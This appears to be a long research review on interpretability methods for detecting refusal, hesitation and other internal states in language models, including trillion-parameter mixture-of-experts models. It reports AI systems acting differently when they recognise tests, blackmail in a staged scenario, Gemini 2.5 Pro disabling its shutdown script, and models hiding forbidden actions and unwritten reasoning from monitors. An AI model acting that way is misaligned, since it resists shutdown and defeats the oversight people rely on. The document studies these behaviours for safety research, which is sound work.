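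### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Opus 4.6. In one test, the model declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

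To measure this awareness more systematically, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts. A grading model checked whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one did. On 186 descriptions, the grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers 97% of the time.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested. The researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise. They also steered the model towards or away from that awareness, and the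 measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.

The steering result is the weakest of these, because the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" and then found that the verbaliser wrote about tests. The rewritten prompts are more informative, but they turned exam questions into casual messages, so they may have changed only whether the model recognised an exam format, not whether it believed it was being tested. The verbaliser, rather than the model, might also have recognised the test. It began as a copy of Opus 4.6, and it could infer from an activation about an affair and a shutdown that the scenario was a safety test. The researchers accept that a verbaliser can infer more than an activation contains, though they think a single activation gives it little to infer from.

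The percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspects a test. With 50 descriptions per transcript, rare grading errors add up, so the comparison with real sessions is essential. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply thousands of tokens long. The descriptions did not refer to a test even right next to the words where the model mentioned one.

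### Asking a model about an injected concept

A model's own reports need similar checks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds two requirements for introspection to the two mentioned earlier, accuracy and a causal link to the state. The causal link must run inside the model, not through words the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, so writing "I am thinking about love" only because of an impulse to say "love" would not count as introspection.

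The researchers created the state themselves so that they knew the correct answer in advance, a method they call concept injection. For example, they recorded the activation just before a model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Then they told the model that they might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed anything, adding the "bread" vector while it processed the question and replied. A response counted as a success only if the model said it had detected a thought before it named the concept, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own words.

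Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. A positive report is therefore much more informative than a denial. Suppose a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials and counts every unsuccessful report as a denial. A denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. A successful report raises it to at least 87%, even if the true false-alarm rate is 3%, which is about the highest rate consistent with zero false alarms in 100 trials.

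These rates depend heavily on the model and the question. Base models often reported an injected thought when there was none, and did no better than chance overall. When the researchers simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Its answer suggested introspection in only two of the 50 trials with an injection.

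The injected vectors did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was normally no, so a general shift towards "yes" does not explain its apparent detection. This may not hold for smaller models. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that Hahami and colleagues found that such a shift could explain apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B.

Detecting an anomaly also seems to be easier than identifying it. Ferrara cites research by Lederman and Mahowald that found this in open models, and there are signs of it in Claude too. When the researchers injected strong random vectors, which represent no known concept, Opus 4.1 sometimes reported a thought, but the words it named, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern. A model's report of "something odd" may therefore be accurate even when its description of it is invented.

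In one experiment, researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When they injected the "bread" vector into activations before the word, Claude more often accepted it as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. Claude's judgment of what it meant to say therefore seems to depend on its earlier activations, but the reasons it gives can be false.

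### Which representations a model can report

Researchers at Anthropic later tried to separate the parts of an activation that a model can report from the parts it can't. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change in an activation on the model's later output. They calculate this effect at many tokens in 1,000 texts and take the average:

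J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The matrix J estimates how a change at one layer alters the final activation at the same token and at later ones. To read a new activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and compare it with the model's stored vector for each word in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(J h)

The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation's effects depend on context. In a question about legs, moving an activation towards "spider" might make the model more likely to say "8", but in most other contexts it would not, so the average mostly retains the tendency to say "spider". The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects.

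The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, but only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. An activation's "J-space" component, as the researchers call it, is the part that a few of these directions can account for. This component never explains more than 10% of the variance in activations, so a method that focuses on reconstructing the whole activation could easily miss it.

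To test whether the J-space affects what the model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but when they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They then split ordinary concept vectors into their J-space component and the rest. The J-space component contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

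This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The evidence from silent reasoning is stronger. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs, the lens detected "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as predicted 70% of the time.

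Other tasks use the same information without relying on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
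| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an inserted French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model must still have encoded that the passage was in Spanish, or it couldn't have continued the passage. The swap had removed that information only from the place the model used for its reports and its answer about authors.

A model can also control its J-space more than the rest of its representation. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python. The word "python" became much more active in the lens, but the reading from a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. Real Python code changed that probe's reading strongly. Across four such properties, including tense and capitalisation, instructions to imagine something changed the lens reading but left the rest of the representation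 almost unchanged. Earlier evidence that models can change their activations on request may therefore apply mainly to the J-space, which is a small part of the representation.

The most relevant result for hesitation concerns an objection that the model left out of its reply. The researchers found pairs of outcomes on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other option. Right after that choice, "BUT" became prominent in the lens, much more so than in the base model or after the option Sonnet 4.5 preferred. Yet in 88% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 went on to argue for the option it had not preferred. This fits the earlier description of reluctance quite well, though the researchers did not remove the "BUT" signal to see whether it affected the reply.

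They did intervene on awareness of being tested. In a blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything. After the directions for these and related words were removed, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This is evidence that the model used these representations, and the descriptions of Opus 4.6 lacked such evidence. In most runs, however, Sonnet 4.5 still refused for ethical reasons.

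### Objections to the workspace comparison

The study takes its title from global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where the other processes can use it and the person can report it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note several close similarities between this workspace and the J-space.

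The J-space is also small, and many parts of the model read from it. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any moment, and one or two at any single layer. Feed-forward layers amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The human workspace is also thought to settle quickly on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. When the researchers fed Claude a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model, activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

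The theory relies on loops between brain regions, but a transformer has none within a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues answer that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for a limited number of steps, and that a model can write down intermediate results and read them again. The theory also includes separate specialised processes that compete for access, which they do not claim to have found. Attention further weakens the comparison, because a model can retrieve what it computed thousands of tokens ago, whereas human working memory fades within seconds.

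Another objection is that the distinction between flexible and automatic tasks may be circular. The researchers say that flexible tasks need the J-space and automatic ones don't, but they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make their claim about automatic tasks true by definition. The lens also has gaps that may distort the results. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and it detects almost nothing in the first third of the model, where there may be content in a form it can't detect.

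The finding that some representations affect reports much more than others does not depend on the comparison with the brain, so none of this undermines it. The comparison matters more for claims about consciousness, on which the study takes no position. Suppressing the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in more mechanical language, but it had the same effect when Claude described a person opening a letter from somebody they had not heard from in years. The suppression may therefore just affect how the model writes about experience. Hugging Face's explainer on the study, *J-Space*, likewise concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

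### Injected pain that models do not report

Ferrara tested whether models could report the pain direction from *The Pain Axis*, a direction that had made models choose to delete a user's photos. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Ferrara added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked the model in a new message to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

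Steering changes what a model writes, so a model might infer its state from its own answer. Ferrara tested for this with a text-only control, which showed each model the same altered answer without steering. If a model named a state only when steered, it would have to be drawing on its activations.

The steered models almost never named pain. Ferrara tried 36 combinations of model, wording and steering strength in the two smaller models, including a version of Qwen altered to remove its trained denial of feelings. The models named pain in only one combination, where Llama did so in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen never named pain in 2,880 steered trials. When the steering continued through the question and the answer, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength used in the original work.

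A probe on the last token before the report could still separate pain from sadness, with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. Ferrara had not steered that token in the main experiment, so attention must have brought the information there from earlier tokens. In the two smaller models, training a small set of additional weights on 80 tasks made the model name the right condition on all the held-out tasks, even though the text was the same in every condition. The state could therefore control the report after training.

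The pain direction also affected what the models did. Given a choice between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the largest Qwen model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

The models may have been right not to call this state pain. When Ferrara steered them while they completed sentences ending in "I feel:", they wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and none of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. As with the earlier work on this direction, "distress" may be a better name. But the choice of word can't explain why the largest Qwen model, unaltered, reported all 17,640 times that nothing had changed. Trained denial doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either, because removing it from the smaller Qwen made the model choose "a non-emotional push" more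 often, even without steering.

The result does not hold for every state. In 6 of 20 comparisons where steering continued during the question, models named sadness or fear 2 to 30 percentage points more often for themselves than for a neutral passage by someone else. Joy and calm also had small effects, mostly on the probabilities that Qwen gave to those answers.

Llama also showed the pattern that Lederman and Mahowald found. With the pain direction at its highest strength and a question that mentioned injected concepts, it reported a change in 8 of 120 trials where the text alone did not lead it to do so, but it was no better at naming the change as pain.

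These findings may be compatible with those from Claude, since the models, concepts and questions were all different. Ferrara cites work by Macar and colleagues, who found that models deny an injected thought by default, and that detection depends on features that suppress this denial. This resembles the "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The pain direction may not activate the denial-suppressing features strongly enough. The workspace study suggests another possibility, that most of the pain direction lies outside the part of the activation that the model uses for its reports. A researcher could test this by splitting the pain direction with the Jacobian lens and injecting the two parts separately.

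### When a report and a probe agree or disagree

Agreement between a report and a probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may depend on the text. If an assistant has just written three paragraphs of caveats, a probe may detect caution in them, and the assistant may read them and report that it was cautious. In Ferrara's experiments, an unsteered model could often recognise the injected emotion from the steered model's answer. Agreement becomes informative when the state could not be inferred from the text alone and changing the state also changes the report. The successful trials of concept injection come close to meeting both conditions.

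If a model reports a state that a probe does not find, the simplest explanation is that the report is invented. Opus 4.1 said it was experiencing something unusual in one in five trials without an injection. But the probe may also have missed the state because it reads the wrong layer or learned a narrower version of the state. A report can therefore be a reason to look further, as the Russian descriptions were.

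A state may be present even if neither the model's own report nor a probe detects it. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4.1 failed to report most injected concepts, and a probe trained on one kind of case often misses others.

The most common disagreement in these studies is that a probe finds something the model does not report. This does not show that the model is lying, which would mean withholding information it could report. The model may not use the information at all, or may use it only in computations that don't feed into its reports. An intervention can help distinguish these cases. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions that a probe had marked as unanswerable, but nobody had shown that the model used the information the probe read. In Ferrara's study, the direction that the models failed to report changed which button they pressed, so their denials were not evidence that the state was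 absent or harmless.

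## What changes in a trillion-parameter model

Outside the companies that build the largest models, most experiments on refusal and hesitation have used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The largest open models now have more than ten times as many. They also use their parameters differently from smaller models, and one of them passes information between layers differently. Both differences affect where a researcher should take readings and what happens when the researcher changes an activation.

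### How a model selects its experts

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them on each token. As *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) explains, every layer after the first has 384 small feed-forward networks, or experts, instead of one large one. A component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The token then passes through the eight selected experts and one shared expert that processes every token, and the layer adds up the results:

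new vector = old vector + attention output + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the vector the experts receive, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the selected experts, and g₁ to g₈ are weights based on the router's scores. The other 376 experts contribute nothing for this token at this layer, though the next token may use some of them.

Moonshot followed K2 with Kimi K3 in July 2026. The figures below come from the K2 report and the model card for *Kimi K3*.

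| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts in each layer after the first | 384 | 896 |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 16, plus 2 shared |
| Numbers per activation | 7,168 | 7,168 |

The activations have grown far less than the parameter count. K2 has 130 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model in the first section, but its activations for a 50-token request contain about 22 million numbers, compared with 6.5 million for the smaller model.

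### Where a state could be

An internal state in a trillion-parameter model could be in the residual stream, as in smaller models. Experts take their input from the stream and add their output to it, and the router computes its scores from it. Anything that affects which experts run must therefore be in the stream in some form, so probes and steering remain reasonable methods.

A state could also depend on particular experts. One expert might write most of the refusal direction, for example, in which case disabling it should make the model decline less often. But such an expert would be hard to find. K2 has 60 × 384 = 23,040 experts besides the shared ones, so a test with a 5% threshold would pick out about 1,150 of them by chance. Each expert also processes only about 2% of tokens. If a researcher takes readings at one token in each of 200 requests, the average expert will have processed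 about four of them. (The last token of the chat template is always the same, so in practice a few experts may process most of the requests there and many may process none.)

The third possibility is that the pattern of selected experts distinguishes declined requests from answered ones. The pattern is easy to record, since it consists of eight expert numbers per layer, but it may reflect only the topic of the request. A researcher could test whether the pattern affects refusal by giving the model a request it would normally answer, forcing the router to select the experts it used for a similar request that the model declined, and checking whether the model now declines.

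Routing also makes interventions less predictable. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.31 and 0.30 and the layer runs only the higher-scoring one. A small push in any direction could reverse their order, and the layer would then run a different expert. Researchers who steer these models should record how many expert selections change, both for the refusal direction and for random directions of the same length. If both change about as many selections but only the refusal direction makes the model refuse, general disruption of the routing can't explain the result.

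### What experts specialise in

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, April 2026) compared neurons in experts with neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks. Neurons are the individual numbers a feed-forward network computes internally. The study examined 12 models and 58 concepts, which covered parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and ordinary text. In ordinary networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

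For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the neurons whose average values differed most between the two halves, and trained probes on one to 64 of them. In experts, a single neuron was often almost as good as 64, while in ordinary networks single neurons did much worse. The advantage was greater in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, which uses a quarter, had less specialised neurons than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. K2 and K3 use about 2%, so their neurons might be even more specialised.

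But the comparison may favour experts. The researchers reported the best result across all layers for ordinary networks, but across all layers and all experts for mixture-of-experts models, so the mixture-of-experts models had many more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that labelled every token as the concept would get an F1 score of 0.97.

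Herbst and colleagues then used a language model to label hundreds of experts. They concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects such as biology. They also noted that the router may select an expert whose output is close to zero, so they judged how active an expert was by what it added to the residual stream.

None of the 58 concepts concerned refusal or hesitation. If experts do specialise in narrow tasks, one that is active during refusals might specialise in starting an apology. Disabling it would then change the wording of the model's refusals but not which requests it refuses.

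### How attention residuals change the residual stream

In an ordinary model, the input to a layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, lists attention residuals among its main changes. This method, which *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) introduced, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

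input to layer = m₀v₀ + m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ

mᵢ = exp(w · norm(vᵢ)) / [exp(w · norm(v₀)) + … + exp(w · norm(vₙ))]

Here v₀ is the starting vector and v₁ to vₙ are the outputs of the earlier layers. Each receiving layer has its own list of numbers w, learned in training, and norm rescales each vector so that long ones don't dominate. The weights m₀ to mₙ add up to 1, and they can differ from token to token because the vectors do.

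Storing every layer's output would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups its layers into blocks. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, lists seven blocks of 12 layers and one of nine in its explainer *Kimi K3*. Within a block, outputs add up as usual. The model stores the total for each finished block, and every layer combines the starting vector, the stored totals and the running total of its own block. Layers in the last block combine up to nine vectors.

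*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes an alternative, objects that this design discards the residual stream at each block boundary. The running total does restart from zero there, but later layers can still retrieve the earlier total from storage.

The most important consequence for researchers concerns steering. In an ordinary model, a vector added to the stream at layer 12 remains there for all later layers. In K3, a vector added to the input of layer 12 affects later layers only through layer 12's output. Adding it to a stored total would have a longer-lasting effect, but each later layer would scale it by the weight it gives that total. With a weight of 0.1, a vector of length 2 would arrive with length 0.2.

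Ablation has a similar problem. Removing a direction from one layer's input leaves it in the stored totals, and the next layer can bring it back. Removing it from every layer's input avoids this. So does removing it from all the vectors in the mix, because the projection of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the projections:

r · (m₀v₀ + … + mₙvₙ) = m₀(r · v₀) + … + mₙ(r · vₙ)

If every projection on the right is 0, so is the one on the left. But changing the stored vectors can also change the weights, so the two kinds of ablation may affect the model differently.

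Directions should still be usable. Each weight multiplies all 7,168 numbers in a vector by the same amount, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction. In a 48-billion-parameter test model with attention residuals, however, the size of the outputs grew within each block and fell back at the next boundary, whereas in an ordinary version it grew with depth. A steering strength that suits the end of one block may therefore be too high at the start of the next.

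The ordinary picture may still be a fair approximation. In a smaller test model, layers generally gave the most weight to the output just before them, with some weight on the starting vector and, in a few cases, on outputs further back. K3 may have learned a different pattern. Researchers will probably see this design again, since *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses it, with smaller blocks.

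### Information that carries over between tokens

K3 also has a new place where a lasting state could be stored. In 24 of its layers, attention looks back at what the model stored for each earlier token. The other 69 layers each keep a set of fixed-size tables, which they update at every token. An update lets the old contents fade, looks up what a table holds for the current token's key, and moves that entry towards a new value. SGLang gives the example of a text that says someone lives in Beijing and later says they have moved to Shanghai. A table that only added entries would return a blend of the two cities, while this kind of update can replace Beijing with Shanghai.

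Each of these layers has 96 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, or about 109 million numbers across all the layers, however long the conversation is. Like an ordinary transformer, K3 computes a new vector for each token, but its tables carry over from one token to the next. Reluctance that arose at token 400 could remain in the tables at token 401, and a probe on activations would detect only what the model had read from them for the current token. There seems to be no published search for such states in K3's tables.

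Written reasoning can also carry a decision into later turns. K3 always reasons in writing before it replies, and according to its model card, developers should keep that reasoning in the conversation. Later turns may therefore start with text that already gives the model's reason for declining something.

### Recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes recording activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons in writing, to train a sparse autoencoder. For a model this large, that training takes billions of tokens. Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At that rate, all 61 layers would take up about 2,000 terabytes.

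Goodfire modified the software that normally serves the model to users. It ran the model on existing text because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but has to generate new text one token at a time. It took each reading after the layer's experts had added their output and the results from all eight GPUs (the processors that run the model) had been combined. A machine with eight GPUs recorded 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines finished in about six hours.

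A less obvious difficulty was matching activations to their tokens. The serving software joins unrelated texts into one batch and splits long texts into pieces, so the recording software had to track where each activation came from. An error here would attach labels to the wrong activations, and a probe trained on them could fail even if the activations contained the relevant information.

Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the recordings and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model generated it. This shows that researchers can use both methods on a trillion-parameter model. It gives little evidence about what the model represents, because Goodfire published pictures of some features and steered outputs but no measurements of either. Goodfire did not report which layer it used, how it implemented the steering, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt activations,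 or how random directions compared. It also reported nothing on refusal or hesitation.

Studying refusal would take much less data. Recording the activations at one token from each of 200 requests, at all 61 layers, produces about 175 megabytes. The 33 terabytes are for an open-ended search for features, which a researcher with labelled requests may not need.

### Predicting how well a probe will work

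It would help to know in advance whether probes work better on larger models. In October 2026, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, reported that their error falls in a regular way as models grow. They built six datasets of up to a million examples each, all made of minimal pairs so that probes couldn't rely on obvious differences in wording:

- **Truth:** a fact about a person or thing, with either the right answer or a wrong one, such as which military service someone belonged to.
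- **Sycophancy:** the same facts in a conversation where the user makes the claim and the assistant agrees. The label is whether the claim is false.
- **Policy violation:** the same content next to a rule it breaks or a rule it doesn't.
- **General harm:** a harmful request and a harmless twin, for example about printing banknotes or stage money.
- **Jailbreak:** the requests from the previous set inside text that pushes the model to comply.
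- **Prompt injection:** the same requests hidden in material that an AI agent might read, such as an email or a web page.

The study trained probes on 20 base models. Seven were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the other 13 came from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 families. One type of probe read the last token at one layer, and the other read every token at every layer. Error was 1 minus the AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

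With a million labels, the error depended on the size of the model:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error for a model with 1 billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the error falls as models grow. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 with the truth dataset, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14%.

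With fewer labels, the error was higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and B is a constant that sets how many labels a probe needs, which was 3,400 in the same experiment. With no labels, the formula gives an error of 0.5, the same as guessing, and as D grows the error approaches E(N). Because D is multiplied by √N, a probe on a larger model needs fewer labels to get close to its lowest possible error.

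The first formula can be extended to the Kimi models, but it isn't clear which size to use. All 20 models use nearly all their parameters on every token, so the experiments can't show whether total or active parameters matter in a mixture-of-experts model. The two choices give quite different predictions:

| Model and size used | N | Predicted error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, active | 32.6 | 0.070 | 0.930 |
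| Kimi K2, total | 1,040 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| Kimi K3, active | 104 | 0.054 | 0.946 |
| Kimi K3, total | 2,800 | 0.026 | 0.974 |

The measured error for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.056. K2 would therefore be easier to read than that model if total size matters, and harder if active size does. Total size could matter because judging whether a statement is true requires knowledge, which a model can store across all its experts. But only the active parameters help to compute any one activation, which is a reason to think active size matters instead.

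The choice matters even more when labels are scarce. With 1,000 labels, the second formula predicts an error of 0.23 using K2's active size and 0.08 using its total size.

These numbers are only rough guesses, because the formulas were fitted to models with at most 72 billion parameters and K2's total is 14 times that. Wu and Wei tested the formulas by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the result for the next larger one. The predictions were within 0.02 in 72% of cases, but 0.02 is more than half of the 0.033 predicted for K2. The rate of improvement also varied between families, and nobody knows the rate for Kimi models. Each doubling in size reduced the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but only 7% in Ministral 3.

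Even if the predictions are right, they concern how easily a probe can recover a label, not whether the model is in a particular internal state. The labels describe the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Every example in the jailbreak and prompt injection datasets ends with the same refusal, so a probe can't succeed there by detecting whether the assistant declined. The models were also base models, not models trained as assistants.

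If information is easier to decode from larger models, more of what a probe can read may have no effect on whether the model declines a request. A successful probe may then be weaker evidence of an internal state than it is in a smaller model.

### Who can study these models

Anyone with enough hardware can study the open models. Moonshot released both the base model and the assistant for K2, so researchers can check what post-training added. It also released the full weights of K3. Another option is DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, it has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token.

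Hardware is a serious obstacle. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, while an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single GPU. A university group could still plausibly rent one large machine for long enough to train probes on a few hundred requests. But Goodfire used 80 GPUs for its recording, and training the autoencoder took additional compute.

Outsiders can study the replies of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and sometimes the probabilities of individual words, but only the developer and anyone it gives access to can record or change activations. Anthropic has published much of the evidence from inside closed models, including its work on emotion directions, answer thrashing and unspoken awareness of being tested. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same models. They also can't tell which results come from models with more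 than a trillion parameters, because Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Claude models.

No published study seems to have tested whether refusal or hesitation in K2, K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro meets the three requirements for an internal state. The closest work on a large open mixture-of-experts model is probably Li and colleagues' study of confidence and perceived risk, in which the largest Qwen model has 235 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues' comparison of 11 kinds of declining included no mixture-of-experts models.

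## Designing a programme to look for these states

Researchers studying refusal and hesitation in a trillion-parameter model could try to explain the whole computation behind a reply or ask a few narrow questions about it. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards narrow questions.

### What the laboratories are working on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a test on current models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

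Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

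In another example, researchers investigated a model's behaviour without using its activations. While solving maths problems in a terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Anyone studying why a model declines should likewise check whether they can answer the question by changing the prompt.

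Anthropic's team has changed direction for similar reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A second reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team therefore works on monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention, and on tracing its causes. A reliable way to detect reluctance that a model doesn't express would help with both.

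### Proposals from research on AI welfare

Other proposals come from people who study whether AI systems could have interests. Eleos AI Research's *Research priorities for AI welfare* lists standardised welfare evaluations as one of its five priorities. *Some promising research directions in AI welfare* asks how post-training shapes a model's preferences and whether researchers can measure how stable its persona is. *AI welfare research needs basic science* argues against starting from a theory of which beings matter morally, and points out that even people committed to such a theory need basic experiments before they can apply it to a language model.

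Some of this work already combines several kinds of evidence. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compares models' statements with their choices, and checks whether their answers to a wellbeing questionnaire stay the same when the prompt is reworded. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and that this sense predicts how safely the model acts. It measures this state with four indicators and applies three tests to Gemma 3 27B.

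Berg and Kaiser (2026) describe the most useful experiment for this purpose in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They told a model that it was visiting two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and had it write a few sentences on each of six visits to each zone. During visits to one zone, they steered the model with a direction built from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. Then they stopped steering and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Models tended to prefer the zone with more positive steering, but they might just have been responding to their own cheerful descriptions.

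In a second version, the model therefore wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only while it processed the turns about one zone. They measured the effect on its choice as

effect = m(steered) − m(unsteered),  m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The text was the same in both cases, so any effect had to come from the stored vectors that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. Five of the seven open models showed a robust effect, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B did not. The effect was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo 2 32B and still small after the first stage of post-training, which trains the model to imitate example replies. It emerged mainly in the next stage, which trains the model to favour some replies over others.

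This shows that a steered state can influence a later choice without leaving any trace in the text. The model seems to have stored something like "this is a good zone". The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone shifted just as much, so the result doesn't show that the model remembered feeling good or bad.

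### Targeted tests or full understanding

The case for targeted tests rests partly on the difficulty of the alternative, near-complete reverse-engineering, which Nanda and colleagues say still looks far out of reach. Autoencoders leave persistent errors, networks compensate when researchers disable a part, and behaviour increasingly depends on long chains of sampled text and tool use. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately. They learned little from this about whether autoencoders were useful, and much more from trying them on specific tasks.

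Targeted tests can still test understanding, as long as they check a prediction that could be false. Arditi and colleagues ran such a test when they ablated the refusal direction.

The argument for full understanding is that a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for clock times. People might carry digits to do such sums, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits would have missed it. "Declining" is likewise a human concept, and a model might divide its possible replies differently.

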